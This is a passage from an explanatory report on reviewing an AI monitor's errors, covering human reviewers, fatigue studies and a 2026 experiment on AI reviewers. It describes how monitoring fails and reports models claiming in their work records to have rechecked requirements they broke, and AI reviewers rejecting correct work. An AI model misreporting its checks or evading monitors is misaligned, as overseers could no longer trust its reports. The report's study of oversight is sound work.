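Punishing every miss could make Ruth escalate anything doubtful, which would protect her but leave someone else with too many cases to read. Counting unnecessary escalations as well as misses would reduce that temptation. The company would also have to give her enough time to do what it holds her accountable for.

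### Adding a second person

If Ruth and a colleague each notice 60% of the monitor's errors independently, together they notice

1 − 0.4² = 84%.

But people may try less hard when someone else is also checking. If two reviewers each noticed only 40% of errors, together they would notice 64%, which is hardly more than one careful person would notice and costs twice as much.

In the 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues that tested training, crews of two were as likely as people working alone to overlook problems the automation hadn't reported and to follow its wrong instructions. In 2023, Cymek and colleagues had 42 people inspect images of circuit boards for defects, half of whom believed a robot had already inspected the boards. In the last part of the experiment, where the robot had missed some defects, that group found an average of 3.3, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The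 two groups spent about the same time and searched about as much of each board, so those who believed the robot had gone first seem to have looked without paying full attention.

Adding a second reader modestly improves breast screening but nearly doubles the reading. Taylor and Potts combined the available studies in 2008 and found that when two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, the odds of detecting a cancer were about 8% higher than with one reader, and slightly fewer patients were recalled.

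A second reviewer is more likely to help Ruth if they don't see her verdict or the monitor's summary and don't know which of her cases they will get. Otherwise both may rely on the same mistaken summary. To save time, the second reviewer could read a random sample of her closed cases, much as the auditors in the last section reread documents that lawyers had rejected.

### Shorter shifts

People watching for rare signals get worse at spotting them within half an hour, as Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s with volunteers who watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests also blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a limit on consecutive approvals seems sensible.

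A trial of about 1.2 million women in English breast screening is a reason for caution (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016). Two readers checked each woman's mammograms in batches, typically of about 35. In half the batches, the second reader went through the images in the opposite order, so that the two readers wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same woman. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women in those batches, compared with 0.87% when both used the same order. Either fatigue didn't matter much in batches that short, or changing the order didn't help.

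Neither finding is directly about transcripts. A screener spends seconds on a bag, while Ruth needs 20 minutes for a transcript, and stopping halfway would make her lose track of what the agent had done. Breaks between cases would be easy to add. Shorter shifts would need more trained reviewers, so a company could first use planted cases to check whether Ruth misses more in the afternoon.

### An AI as the second reviewer

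Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, because a model can read every case and doesn't get bored. People have worried that the reviewing model would believe whatever the first model claimed to have verified, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem.

The researchers had five AI models review recommendations of restaurants that were supposed to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence always included a customer review that revealed this. The researchers varied only the record of work attached to each recommendation. Some recommendations had no record, while others had a step-by-step account in which the model that made the recommendation claimed to have checked everything. In some accounts, that model also claimed to have rechecked the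 requirement in question, including when the recommendation broke it.

Across 4,551 judgments, the reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the record looked like. But they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when there was no record and 60% when there was a detailed one. They seem to have found more claims to doubt in the longer records.

Often, the reviewers complained that they couldn't tell which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name removed this complaint and reduced wrong rejections, but three of the five models still rejected more correct work when the record was longer:

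| AI reviewer | No record, unlabelled | Longest record, unlabelled | No record, labelled | Longest record, labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |

The percentages are shares of correct recommendations that each model rejected. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed little. Without labels, Opus 4.6 went from 22% to 30% and Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%, increases that could have been due to chance. Five models are too few to show why some were more susceptible. Qwen was just as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so a company couldn't find Qwen's mistakes by looking for low confidence.

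Chen and colleagues calculate that with half the work flawed, adding a detailed record is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Flaws are usually much rarer. If only 1% of the work were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as bad, because there would be far more correct work to reject and far fewer errors to catch. If people then had to read every rejected case, the AI could fill Ruth's queue when it was meant to reduce her workload.

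A company can reduce this risk by labelling the evidence clearly and leaving out the first model's account of how carefully it worked. It should also test the AI reviewer on known harmless cases, because a test with only harmful cases would have given all five models nearly perfect scores.

The experiment didn't test how well these models find hidden errors, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always in view. Finding hidden errors is the harder part of monitoring. A second AI that reads only the first one's summary can't detect what the summary leaves out, and one with similar training may miss the same things in the full transcript. Before relying on a second AI, the company should plant cases that its monitor is known to miss and count how many the second AI catches.
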